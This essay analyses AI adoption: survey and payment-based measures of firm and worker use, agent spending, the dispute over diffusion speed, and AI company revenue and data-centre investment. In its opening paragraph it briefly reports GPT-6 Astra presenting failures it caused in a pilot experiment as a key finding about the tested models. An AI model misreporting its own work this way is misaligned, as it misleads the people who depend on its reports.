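Hong and colleagues ran a test closer to employment, giving six models 11 tasks from Epoch AI's regular work and judging the results by the standards they apply to staff. The two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. An employee would have had to notice the mistake and repeat the experiment, so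 work that meets 65% of the requirements saves much less than 65% of the labour.

In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the newest models did not meet the employee standard either. But Epoch AI had already dropped one task, making basic charts, from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step. Adoption may often happen this way, with little saving until AI can do a task well enough that nobody has to redo it. The central claim of the remote-worker argument is that AI would improve over months in a job, but a test of separate tasks can't show whether it would.

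The argument also applies only to work that someone could do remotely. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, but adds that most jobs involve many tasks besides using a computer.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that barriers outside the technology would still limit adoption even if AI could improve itself. *AI is Not Normal Technology* concedes that they may be completely right about diffusion, but counters that slow adoption "tells you about institutions, not about the thing being adopted." That is a fair objection to using slow adoption as a measure of how powerful AI is, but it doesn't help a forecaster of adoption, who needs to know about the institutions.

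### Which obstacles capability removes

The remote-worker argument is strongest for private office work, where most of the cost of adopting AI comes from checking its output and integrating it, and weakest where someone outside the firm has to agree to the change.

| Obstacle | What it raises or reduces | Would a more capable AI remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Poor reliability | Raises checking and error costs | Yes, once firms have evidence that they can trust it |
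| Tacit knowledge | Raises integration cost | Mostly, if the AI can learn on the job |
| Private data | Raises integration cost | Partly; it needs fewer examples but still needs permission |
| Liability | Raises error cost | Partly; mistakes become rarer, but someone must still pay for them |
| Regulation | Raises checking cost or forbids the use | No, unless lawmakers change the rules |
| Slow procurement | Raises integration cost | Partly; the AI can do the technical work but not approve the budget |
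| Need for joint action | Reduces the gain to each firm | Mostly not |

A firm would need time to trust even a perfectly reliable AI. It would have to see the AI handle about 300 contracts in a row without a costly mistake to be 95% confident that such mistakes occur in fewer than 1% of contracts. A firm with 200 contracts a year would need 18 months, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model. The firm could instead rely on other firms' results, if their contracts were similar and they were willing to share.

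Competition can spread AI despite some obstacles that existing firms never overcome. Second Thoughts suggests that startups, lightly regulated countries, or companies that ignore rules as Uber ignored taxi laws might adopt AI first and take customers from the rest. But competition has less effect where the law limits who may offer a service, since even a new law firm needs licensed lawyers. It has no effect where there is only one provider. For example, an airline unhappy with air traffic control has no other system to switch to.

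## What has been measured since 2022

In 2026, estimates of the share of firms using AI ranged from a quarter to nearly nine in ten. They differ mainly in which firms they cover, how heavily they weight large ones, and what they count as use. Surveys of workers give another range. Most of these figures count users but don't measure how much they use AI, which has grown much less evenly than the number of users.

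### Counts of firms

The Census Bureau runs the largest regular count of American firms that use AI, as part of its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Every two weeks the survey goes to 200,000 businesses from a pool of 1.2 million, so each business answers every twelve weeks (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). When the Bureau first asked about AI in September 2023, 3.7% of businesses had used it in the previous two weeks (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The share was 19.8% in the survey that closed on 3 May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October, according to Kent Applied.

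Ramp measures AI adoption from businesses' payments rather than survey answers. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026), which compares several adoption measures, reports that 55.9% of the businesses in Ramp's data paid for AI in September 2026. It also describes a survey published in August by the consultancy McKinsey, in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI. The British government's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026) found that 32% of businesses used AI, up from 16% a year earlier. The four-country survey of executives by Yotzov and colleagues put the figure at 69%. The Atlanta Fed (2026), which ran the American part of that survey, reports 78% for the United States.

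| Measure | Who and when | What counts as use | Result | What moves the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Representative sample of US businesses with employees, to 4 October 2026 | Used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 24.6% | Every firm counts equally, so very small ones dominate |
| Ramp | US businesses that pay through Ramp, September 2026 | Paid an AI supplier that month | 55.9% | Many technology and finance customers raise it; free tools and AI inside other software are missing |
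| British government | 3,503 UK businesses by telephone, January to April 2026 | Business reports using AI | 32% | Covers ordinary businesses, not one company's customers |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia, November 2025 to January 2026 | Firm currently uses some form of AI | 69% | Large employers get more weight |
| McKinsey | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, May to June 2026 | Organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | Nearly 90% | 36% work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion |

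The ranking of industries depends on the source. FRED Blog, using Ramp's data, puts health care behind manufacturing and retail. In the Census survey, health care and social assistance was above the national average in early October, at 27.6%, while retail was well below it in May, at about 14%. Retailers that run their spending through Ramp are probably not typical of the industry. Adoption also varies within broad industries. Kent Applied found that nursing and residential care facilities used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care.

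### How the question changes the answer

Until October 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". A restaurant that used AI only to write its advertisements could truthfully answer no. In November the Bureau changed the wording to "any of its business functions", and the share answering yes rose from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). A government shutdown stopped the survey for about six weeks just before the change, but at the earlier pace adoption would have grown by only about half a percentage point in that time.

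The new question probably still undercounts AI use. The European Union's survey gives firms a list of eight technologies, such as speech recognition and image recognition, and asks whether they use any of them for any purpose. Of the European firms that use AI, 35% use it for marketing and sales, 31% for organising their business, and only 21% in production, so the share of firms that use AI for any purpose is about five times the share that use it in production. The St. Louis Fed's economists applied this ratio to the American production figure for early 2025, about 7%, and predicted that 34% of American firms used AI for some purpose. When the Census Bureau later asked American firms about use for any purpose, it found half that share.

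One explanation is that managers recognise more uses when they see a list. A manager who answers no to a question about "AI" may remember the firm's automatic transcription after reading "speech recognition". The Census Bureau's supplementary surveys, which cover more technologies and business functions, also show higher rates. But American firms may use AI in a different mix of functions from European ones. If so, 34% was not a good prediction.

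The survey question changed again on 19 October 2026. Following an executive order, it now uses the term "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called artificial intelligence, and includes different examples. Willison wondered whether this would affect the answers. The first two results under the new wording were 24.2% and 25.0%, so there is no sign of a large effect so far.

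Small changes in the series are easy to overinterpret. In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart titled "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies" because use among firms with at least 250 employees fell from about 14% to 12% over the summer. Under the broader question, the rate for firms of this size rose from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October.

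The survey also asks firms whether they expect to be using AI in six months. Their answers are a simple demand-side forecast that can be checked against later use. A paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, described by TechInformed, makes this comparison. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by only 14%. In the fourth quarter of 2025, just over 20% expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% did. More recently, firms have underestimated their use. Between December 2025 and May 2026, no more than 23% expected to be using AI six months later, but 25% were by the start of November. Firms seem to know their own plans fairly well, though six months is a short horizon for forecasting AI adoption.

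### Large firms and small firms

About 90% of American firms have fewer than 20 employees, and together these firms employ about a fifth of workers. John Haltiwanger, an economist who works with the Census Bureau on its AI questions, says in the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026) that this explains much of the disagreement between surveys. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which Haltiwanger co-wrote, found that the 18% of firms using AI around the end of 2025 employed 32% of workers.

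A rate of 16% among firms with fewer than 20 employees and 36% among the rest would produce both figures:

share of firms = 0.9 × 16% + 0.1 × 36% = 18%

share weighted by employment = 0.2 × 16% + 0.8 × 36% = 32%

Industry explains much of the remaining difference. Haltiwanger and colleagues found adoption rates of 50 to 70% among larger firms in industries that use a lot of AI, close to the rates in the surveys of executives, which draw on a similar mix of firms. The employment-weighted figure is usually more relevant for forecasting economic output or jobs, because a change at a firm with 5,000 employees affects far more work than a change at a shop with three.

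In October 2026, firms with one to four employees were slightly more likely to use AI (23.3%) than firms with five to nine (21.1%) or ten to nineteen (22.1%), so AI use does not rise steadily with firm size. A plausible reason is that an owner with two employees can start using a chatbot without asking anyone and has no specialist to hand the work to.

Weighting by employment also helps explain why workers report so much more AI use than firms do, but it leaves a gap. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of people in a national survey used generative AI for work in November 2025. At about the same time, Census data showed that firms whose workers used AI in their tasks employed 41% of workers. Both figures can be right only if every worker at those firms used AI and nobody at any other firm did. It is much more likely that managers don't know about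 some of their staff's use, or that workers overstate it. The St. Louis Fed's economists are right that the disagreement between firm and worker surveys is "mostly illusory".

### What workers and consumers report

The national survey that Allen cites is the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming use it to track generative AI use. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reported that 54.6% of adults used generative AI at work or at home, ten percentage points more than a year earlier.

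The St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?* tracks the work figures to the second quarter of 2026. The last two rows of the table below are ratios of those figures, calculated on the assumption that users and non-users work the same number of hours.

| | Second half of 2024 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employed adults who used generative AI for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
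| Share of all work hours assisted by AI | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Share of all work hours saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| Share of a user's own hours assisted by AI | 14.5% | 16.1% |
| Hours saved for each hour assisted | 0.39 | 0.35 |

The number of users grew by 39%, while the share of each user's working time that involved AI grew by 11%. Most of the increase in AI-assisted hours therefore came from new users. In a 40-hour week, the average user had AI help for about six and a half hours and saved a little over two hours.

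AI models improved greatly over this period, but the time workers reported saving per hour of use fell slightly, from 0.39 to 0.35 hours. These figures rely on workers' guesses about how long tasks would have taken without AI, so the small decline means little, but a large gain would probably have shown up. Newer users may have jobs that suit AI less well, which would hide gains among early users. Some workers may also have used better models to do better work in the same time.

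Workers use generative AI across almost the whole economy, but a typical user finds it helpful for only a few parts of the job. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) covers nearly 14,000 workers surveyed between August 2025 and May 2026. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI, but at least half did in only 40% of occupations. The drop is much steeper for individual tasks. In more than 40% of tasks, at least a fifth of the people who do the task use AI for it, but at least half do in fewer than 3%.

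Students adopted AI faster than workers. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports that 82.5% of students at Middlebury College in Vermont used generative AI for academic work in the winter of 2024–25, up from under 10% two years earlier. Only 10.6% used it daily or almost daily. The college had not built a new curriculum around AI, and students did not need one, because a student can decide alone to use AI on an essay. Contractor and Reyes also think it helped that one tool replaced several, such as homework sites, grammar checkers and video tutorials. The result suggests how fast adoption can be when the person who benefits also makes the decision and already owns the equipment.

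AI companies have also studied their own logs, which don't depend on people's memories. OpenAI estimated that about 10% of the world's adults were using ChatGPT by July 2025. Messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of the total, so growth in ChatGPT's use is a poor guide to growth in AI use at work. In an early 2025 study of over four million Claude conversations, Anthropic found that software development and writing made up nearly half. In 57% of conversations people worked with the AI, by asking it to explain or improve something, and in 43% they handed over the task. Each study covers only one company's users, and Claude has always attracted an unusual number of programmers.

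ChatGPT grew from about 110 million users in January 2024 to 350 million that December and 500 million in April 2025, according to figures that Epoch AI collected. Paying users rose from 6 million to 20 million over the same 15 months, but their share of all users fell from about 5.5% to 4%. Most of the new users were on free versions, which at the time gave little or no access to the best models.

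### How heavily firms use AI

Firms that adopt AI tend to use it for only a few purposes. Among firms that used AI in the Census supplement, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. In most firms where workers used AI, they used it for three or fewer kinds of task, mainly writing, analysing documents and looking things up. The executives' average of an hour and a half a week is less than the average American worker's. If 6.3% of all work hours involve AI, a full-time worker averages about two and a half hours a week, counting those who never use it.

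Payment data show a much wider range. In June 2026, when Ramp began publishing these figures, the median firm spent $11.38 a month per employee on AI, the top 10% of firms spent $611, and the top 1% spent $7,450. Ramp's economists estimated that even the top 1% were spending less than half of a typical engineer's salary per employee. By October, spending had risen by roughly 40% at both the median firm, where it reached about $16, and the top 1%. The gap between the two is so large that heavy users could double their use without any change in the adoption rate or in what a typical firm does.

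The figures for the top 1% are volatile. In August they fell by 9.7%, from $7,976 to $7,205, and Ramp offered explanations including engineers' summer holidays, price cuts, and companies making cheaper models the default for their staff. Spending also understates growth in volume when prices fall. Ramp's customers paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March and 68 cents in early September, so a firm that spent the same amount at both dates would have bought about 70% more tokens, though some would have come from cheaper models.

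### Have agents changed intensity in 2026?

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, such as writing and testing a program, while its user does something else. It uses far more tokens than a chatbot because it reads files, tries things and checks the results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) described agent use as still early in 2025. No survey has yet regularly tracked agent use among ordinary firms, but Ramp's figures are indirect evidence that agents have become important to a small group of firms in 2026.

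At 68 cents per million tokens, $7,205 would buy more than ten billion tokens for each employee each month. If the heaviest users paid ten times the average price, they would still get about a billion. A person reading nonstop for a working month would get through only a few million, so nearly all of those tokens must pass between pieces of software without anyone reading them.

Some of that software may be serving customers rather than working as agents for employees. A ten-person startup that sells an AI service could spend a huge amount per employee on tokens for its customers while using little AI in its own work. TechInformed, citing Ramp, reports that firms with venture capital spend a median of $76 per employee a month, compared with $7 at firms owned by private equity, and many venture-backed firms build AI products. Products billed by use made up 36% of spending on AI built into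 other software, up from 24% a year earlier, according to Ramp's *2026 Summer Business Spending Report* (2026). This is consistent with a growing number of heavy users, though sellers may also have changed their prices to cover their own costs.

The worker survey cannot settle the question, because it measures people's time. A programmer who starts an agent at six in the evening and reads the result the next morning might report 20 minutes of AI use for what would have been a day's work. Time saved should capture the difference, but only if the programmer counts a task they never had to do. As agents spread, hours of use will become a worse measure of how much work AI does. Token counts can overstate that work, because an agent that fails and tries again ten times uses more tokens than one that succeeds at once.

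Token use per person had already risen before agents were common. OpenAI reported that token volume on its systems grew fiftyfold between November 2023 and October 2024. ChatGPT's user base grew 2.5 to 3 times, so Epoch AI estimated that tokens per user grew up to 20 times, though it cautioned that longer answers could explain part of this. Over roughly the same period, Pew Research Center surveys found hardly any change in how often Americans said they used chatbots. People may have pasted in longer documents and received longer replies without using AI more often.

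The evidence so far is consistent with AI use intensifying sharply at perhaps one firm in a hundred and slowly elsewhere. The median firm spends $16 per employee a month, about the price of a basic subscription, which leaves little money for agents that work for hours at a time.

### What firms say has changed, and what holds them back

Executives reported very little effect from AI up to the start of 2026. More than 90% told Yotzov and colleagues that it had not changed employment at their firms over the past three years, and 89% reported no effect on sales per employee. In the Census Bureau's survey in the winter of 2023–24, when about 5% of firms used AI, 2.8% of firms said AI had raised their total employment and 2.6% said AI had lowered it. Two years later, the figures were 2.3% and 2.0%, although far more firms used AI.

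McKinsey's respondents were more positive, and 37% credited AI with some increase in operating profit. The results are compatible because McKinsey asked people at larger organisations and counted even small gains. Neither survey measured what profits would have been without AI.

In the Census data, firms that used AI in more functions and made more related investments were also more likely to have cut jobs. Haltiwanger thinks these firms may be showing the first signs of the displacement people worry about. However, only 2% of firms reported cuts, and a firm already planning to shrink might well reorganise and adopt AI at the same time.

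The executives expect more from the next three years, with productivity rising by 1.4% on average and by 2.25% in the United States. They expect the share of firms using AI to grow only from 69% to 75%, so they are predicting that most of the gain will come from better use of AI at firms that already use it. They also expect employment to fall by 0.7%, while their employees in the United States expect it to rise by 0.5%.

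The Census Bureau first asked businesses why they did not use AI in the winter of 2023–24. The most common answer was that AI did not apply to their business. This answer is ambiguous. A roofing company may have been right that the AI of 2023 could do nothing useful for it, in which case better AI would change its answer. Or the owner may never have considered using AI for quotes and invoices, even though it could already help with them. A capability-side model can account for the first case but will miss the second, where adoption depends on the owner recognizing an existing use.

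Rules and poor information also hold back use. Contractor and Reyes found that an explicit ban lowered the share of students who intended to use AI by 39 percentage points. Nearly a fifth of students misunderstood their institution's rules, and only 10% knew that the college provided premium AI tools. Firms that buy AI without telling staff what they may do with it are likely to have the same problem. Cost now limits use as well as discouraging adoption, since some of Ramp's customers steer staff away from the most expensive models.

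### The dispute over speed

Epoch AI and *AI as Normal Technology* use much of the same evidence but reach opposite views of how fast AI is spreading. Epoch AI relies on its comparison of ChatGPT with household technologies. Electricity took about four decades to reach 70% of households, and the telephone took about six. Later products spread faster, and the fitted time to reach 70% fell from around 40 years in 1900 to 17 in 2000. Extending the trend to 2022 gives about 12 years to reach half of households, and ChatGPT was well ahead of that pace.

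The comparison has some weak points. Epoch AI fitted its trend only to products that eventually reached 70% of households, so it left out failures and the internet, for which the data ended in 2005. It also had to estimate American users by multiplying ChatGPT's worldwide users by the American share of visits to its website, which put weekly use at 30% of the population around the spring of 2025. That estimate is probably too high, because a Pew survey in early 2025 found that only 34% of American adults had ever used ChatGPT, and almost all of them would have had to use it every week.

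Epoch AI's conclusion holds even with a much lower estimate. Bick and colleagues, who did not rely on website visits, found that more than half of working-age adults used generative AI within three years of ChatGPT's release. The household trend implied that this would take 12 years. AI adoption looks less exceptional at work. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* cites national survey evidence that generative AI is spreading about as fast as personal computers did in the 1980s.

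Narayanan and Kapoor object most strongly to a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, far sooner than Instagram, Spotify or Netflix. In AI as Normal Technology, they point out that a social network has little use until a user's friends join, that Spotify was initially invitation-only, and that Netflix charged a subscription. Threads, a social media app, grew even faster than ChatGPT at first but then disappointed. They argue that growth over two months reflects curiosity, and that ChatGPT only doubled its users in the following year.

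They were right about 2023, but growth then picked up again. From January 2024 to April 2025 the number of users doubled about every seven months. When curiosity drives a new product's growth, the fastest sustained growth doesn't usually come in the second year, so people must have been finding uses for this one.

Their better argument concerns how people use AI once they have it. It rests partly on the finding that fewer than 1% of users used "thinking" models on a given day, but that figure described free users and is now out of date. In August 2025, shortly after the release of GPT-5, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported that daily use of such models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Free users' use rose about sevenfold within days of the switch to automatic model choice, so some limits on how intensively people use AI can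 disappear quickly without anyone learning a new habit. Even after the change, about three quarters of Plus subscribers did not use a thinking model on a typical day.

Medicine is a better example of slow change in how people use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors said they used AI, much of it for tasks like transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. A model that counted every doctor who used AI would have shown rapid adoption, even though use for diagnosis barely grew.

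The user counts and the survey by Bick and colleagues support Epoch AI's claim that people have started using AI unusually quickly. The data on hours, tasks and business functions support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that most people and firms have changed their work only a little, at least up to mid-2026. Ramp's spending figures don't fit either account well, because they show a few firms using AI far more than the typical firm does. Other firms may follow them, or these may be AI startups whose way of using AI will never suit businesses such as restaurants.

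Whether an adoption forecast comes true can also depend on which measure of adoption is used. By Ramp's measure, half of American businesses were using AI by March 2026. In the Census survey, the share rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. If that share keeps growing at the same pace along a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, it will reach half around the end of 2028.

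## How revenue links demand to computing power

AI companies' revenue is useful to both demand-side and capability-side forecasters. It shows how much people and firms will pay for AI, which a count of adopters does not, and it helps pay for the growth in computing power that capability-side forecasts assume. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic had $16.28 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development. This research spending was about 60% of revenue and four times what the company spent on running its models for customers.

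### Extending the revenue trend

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project described the simplest way to get a timeline from revenue, which is to extend the trend until AI accounts for most of the world's output. It put the revenue of frontier AI companies at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. To reach $100 trillion, revenue would have to grow by a factor of 5,000, which would take

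T = ln(5,000) / ln(4.1) = 6.0 years

and would end around the close of 2031. The table shows how the wait depends on the growth rate and the threshold.

| Growth per year | Years to $10 trillion | Years to $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 9.0 | 12.3 |
| 4.1-fold | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| 10-fold | 2.7 | 3.7 |

The forecasters give this method some weight but do not trust it much. Every earlier technology industry that grew this fast eventually levelled off. AI might be an exception because in principle it can do any kind of work, but customers can't spend more than they earn, and early growth is as poor a guide to the ceiling on revenue as it is to the ceiling on adoption. Growth rates also change often, so the forecasters would rather predict what drives them. Nobody knows how much revenue AI would be earning by the time it can do everything people can.

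### Revenue as a function of capability

The method that the project added in August 2026 relates revenue to capability instead of to time. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index and the annualised revenue of the leading model developer. So far, that revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index:

R = R₀ × 10^((C − C₀)/15)

Here C is the index score, R is revenue, and C₀ and R₀ are their current values. The forecasters guess how much revenue the leading company will have when it first builds an Automated Coder, and the equation converts that revenue into a capability level. The rest of their model estimates when AI will reach that level.

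Suppose the threshold were $1 trillion, an invented figure, and the leading company's revenue were $81 billion. Revenue would have to grow about 12-fold, which corresponds to a rise of 16.4 points on the index. The index has been rising by about 15 points a year, so this would take 13 months. Extending the revenue trend over time gives the same date as long as capability improves at a steady rate. If a shortage of data centres halved the rate of progress, the index-based forecast would lengthen to 26 months, while the revenue trend would still give 13.

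The equation leaves out how a company divides its computing power between customers and research, and how much profit it makes from serving customers. A company could raise its revenue without improving its models by moving chips from research to customers. The forecasters admit that revenue might not grow exponentially with capability even if these factors stayed constant. They use judgment to account for all this. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but they expected a slowdown and set their median for current growth at five- to sevenfold. With sixfold growth per 15 points, the wait in the example rises from 13 months to 17.

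The equation also leaves out the time firms take to adopt AI. If they need two years to make full use of a new model, revenue in a given year partly reflects what AI could do two years earlier. An AI company might also keep its best model for internal use, and that model would then earn nothing directly, however capable it was.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

AI companies usually publish a *run rate*, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic multiplies its usage fees from the latest 28 days by 13, then adds monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12 (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). One strong month can therefore raise the figure a lot.

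Anthropic's annualized revenue run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, and $47 billion in May, according to Fortune (2026). Ehsan puts it at about $71 billion on 30 September and $81 billion on 31 October. The run rate grew at an annualized rate of about 50-fold from the end of 2025 to late May, then 3.7-fold from late May to the end of October, which is below the range the AI Futures Project had assumed. The annualized rate for October alone was higher, at nearly fivefold, but Anthropic warns investors that growth will slow, possibly sharply.

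The quarterly accounts show a similar slowdown, with Anthropic's revenue growth falling from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, when revenue reached $17 billion (Nolan, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). Most of that revenue came from customers who pay by the token rather than by subscription (MarketWatch, *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge*, 2026).

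OpenAI's revenue run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. It had hardly changed in two months and was about 20% below the company's internal target.

This shortfall is separate from an earlier $20 billion gap. In October, The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) reported that OpenAI had previously indicated a revenue run rate of $70 billion for September. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, attributes the difference to accounting. If a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. It had calculated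 the $70 billion by Anthropic's method so that investors could compare the two companies. By that method, OpenAI was at $70 billion and Anthropic at $71 billion at the end of September.

Much of the change since then may be due to competition. The report that Forlini cites attributes OpenAI's stagnation partly to the poor reception of GPT-6.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives a similar explanation for Anthropic's weaker third quarter, when users disliked several of its models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. A company's revenue depends on how its models compare with its rivals', so a forecaster who follows only the leading company can mistake customers won from a rival for new demand.

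Adding the two companies' revenues together reduces this problem. Their latest run rates total about $131 billion, although the sum mixes two accounting methods. A simple extrapolation of the December 2025 trend gave about $65 billion by the end of October 2026, so revenue has grown considerably faster than projected.

### The investment loop

Companies have to order data centres well before they know how many customers they will have, so investment depends on expected demand. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in future spending, or 11 times its run rate, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

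The cloud companies that build most of the data centres invest based on such commitments. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) add up capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. It rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. Company and analyst forecasts for 2026 total about $755 billion, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1.09 trillion for 2027. The 2026 figure equals about 2.4% of American GDP, whereas telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% in the late 1990s.

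Once the data centres are running, AI companies use them to train stronger models and to serve customers. Stronger models can do work that earlier ones could not, which brings in new spending. If this spending meets expectations, investors will finance another, larger round of data centres.

A rough calculation shows how much money the loop needs. The five companies' spending in 2026 is about $600 billion higher than in 2022. If the equipment lasts five years and investors want a 10% annual return, it has to earn

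$600 billion × 0.10 / (1 − 1.10⁻⁵) = $158 billion a year

after running costs. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate is lower than that before they have paid any costs. They are not the only source of income, because the cloud companies also sell AI to other customers and use it in their own products. But the spending planned for 2027 would have to earn its own return on top.

Wachter and Wachter conclude that the five companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in proportion to investment. They also find that productivity in the AI sector would have to rise by a factor of about 2.7 to justify the investment. Investment on this scale is good evidence that executives expect a boom, but the executives could be wrong about demand.

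### Where slow adoption would break the loop

Errors in expected growth compound into larger errors in capacity. Suppose a company orders computing power two years ahead and expects demand to quadruple each year. It will order enough for 16 times today's demand. If demand only doubles each year, it will reach four times today's level, and three quarters of the capacity ordered will be idle.

Kahn reports that Anthropic must pay for much of the cloud spending it has promised even if its customers use little, while many of those customers can cut back or leave with "limited or no notice". At the end of June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, roughly one-eightieth of Anthropic's promised spending. The company has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

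Slow adoption by typical firms would not necessarily break the loop, because a small number of heavy users provide much of the revenue. Ehsan reports that the number of Anthropic customers paying at least $100,000 rose from just over 950 to more than 11,900 in a year, a rate similar to its revenue growth. The loop is at risk if these customers stop increasing their spending before others replace them.

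Cash reserves give the AI companies some time. Forlini reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion this year and has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for almost three years at that rate. Anthropic had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including a credit line. But lenders and investors could lose confidence long before the cash runs out. OpenAI is already struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering its valuation and the amount it wanted.

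The Bank of England warned about this dependence on finance in November 2026. It estimated that the largest cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds that year, over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings (Dow Jones, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these companies' debts, leases, guarantees and purchase commitments came to just over $4 trillion, which is the amount they could have to pay, not an expected loss.

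The Bank called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". If a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI company, which then spends it on the cloud company's data centres, the cloud company reports $10 billion in sales although no outside customer has bought anything. Ehsan notes that some of the money Amazon and Alphabet put into Anthropic returns to them this way, which makes it hard to tell how much of the demand would exist without their investment.

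If AI companies' revenue disappointed, lenders would probably charge more or stop lending, and cloud companies would start fewer data centres. Projects already under construction would still open, so the effect on AI's capabilities would come later. Eventually, computing power would grow more slowly than capability-side forecasters had assumed. Slow adoption in 2027 could therefore delay the more capable AI expected in 2029.

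A fall in AI companies' share prices need not reduce the capital they have already built up. *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero, 2026) models an economy in which overoptimistic investors finance a large stock of AI capital. Income then shifts towards the owners of capital, who save more of it, and the extra saving lowers interest rates enough to sustain the larger stock. If investors lose their optimism after rates have fallen that far, prices fall but the capital remains. If they lose it earlier, investment collapses and the economy returns to its old path. The model is theoretical and does not establish how close the economy is to that point. AI chips also go out of date quickly, so a long pause in investment would reduce useful capacity more than it would with longer-lived equipment.

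### When computing power limits use

Demand can also exceed capacity. Anthropic spent $5 billion on extra computing power bought at short notice in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Nolan reports that, according to Anthropic's filing, this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts. The company gives this spending as the main reason that an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. Anthropic probably would not have paid such prices if its existing contracts had met its needs, though some of the extra capacity may have gone to research rather than customers.

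A company that cannot get more chips has to raise its prices, limit how much each customer may use, or take chips away from research. The first two hold back use. If customers want 50% more tokens but the company can supply only 20% more, use will grow by only 20%, and a forecaster might wrongly conclude that demand is nearing its ceiling. Taking chips from research avoids this but slows work on the next model, so strong demand can temporarily hold back capability.

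The price of computing power can help distinguish a shortage of capacity from weak demand. It rises in a shortage and falls when weak demand leaves chips idle. Anthropic's third quarter looks like a shortage by this test. But the company also cut its own prices, so competition for customers seems to have affected those prices more than the cost of chips did.

Capacity would become a much tighter limit if ordinary firms began to use AI as heavily as the top 1% of Ramp's customers, which spent $10,200 per employee a month in October. At that rate, AI for 16 million people, about a tenth of American workers, would cost nearly $2 trillion a year, or 15 times OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate. More efficient models would reduce the number of chips needed, but companies would still have to build many more data centres to support this much use.

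### Why revenue is a poor measure of use

Revenue is price multiplied by quantity, so it can fall while use is growing. The result depends on how strongly customers respond to a lower price, which economists call the *elasticity* of demand. If quantity is proportional to P^(−ε), where P is the price and ε the elasticity, then

revenue ∝ P^(1 − ε)

A price cut raises revenue when demand is elastic (ε greater than 1) and lowers it when demand is inelastic (ε less than 1).

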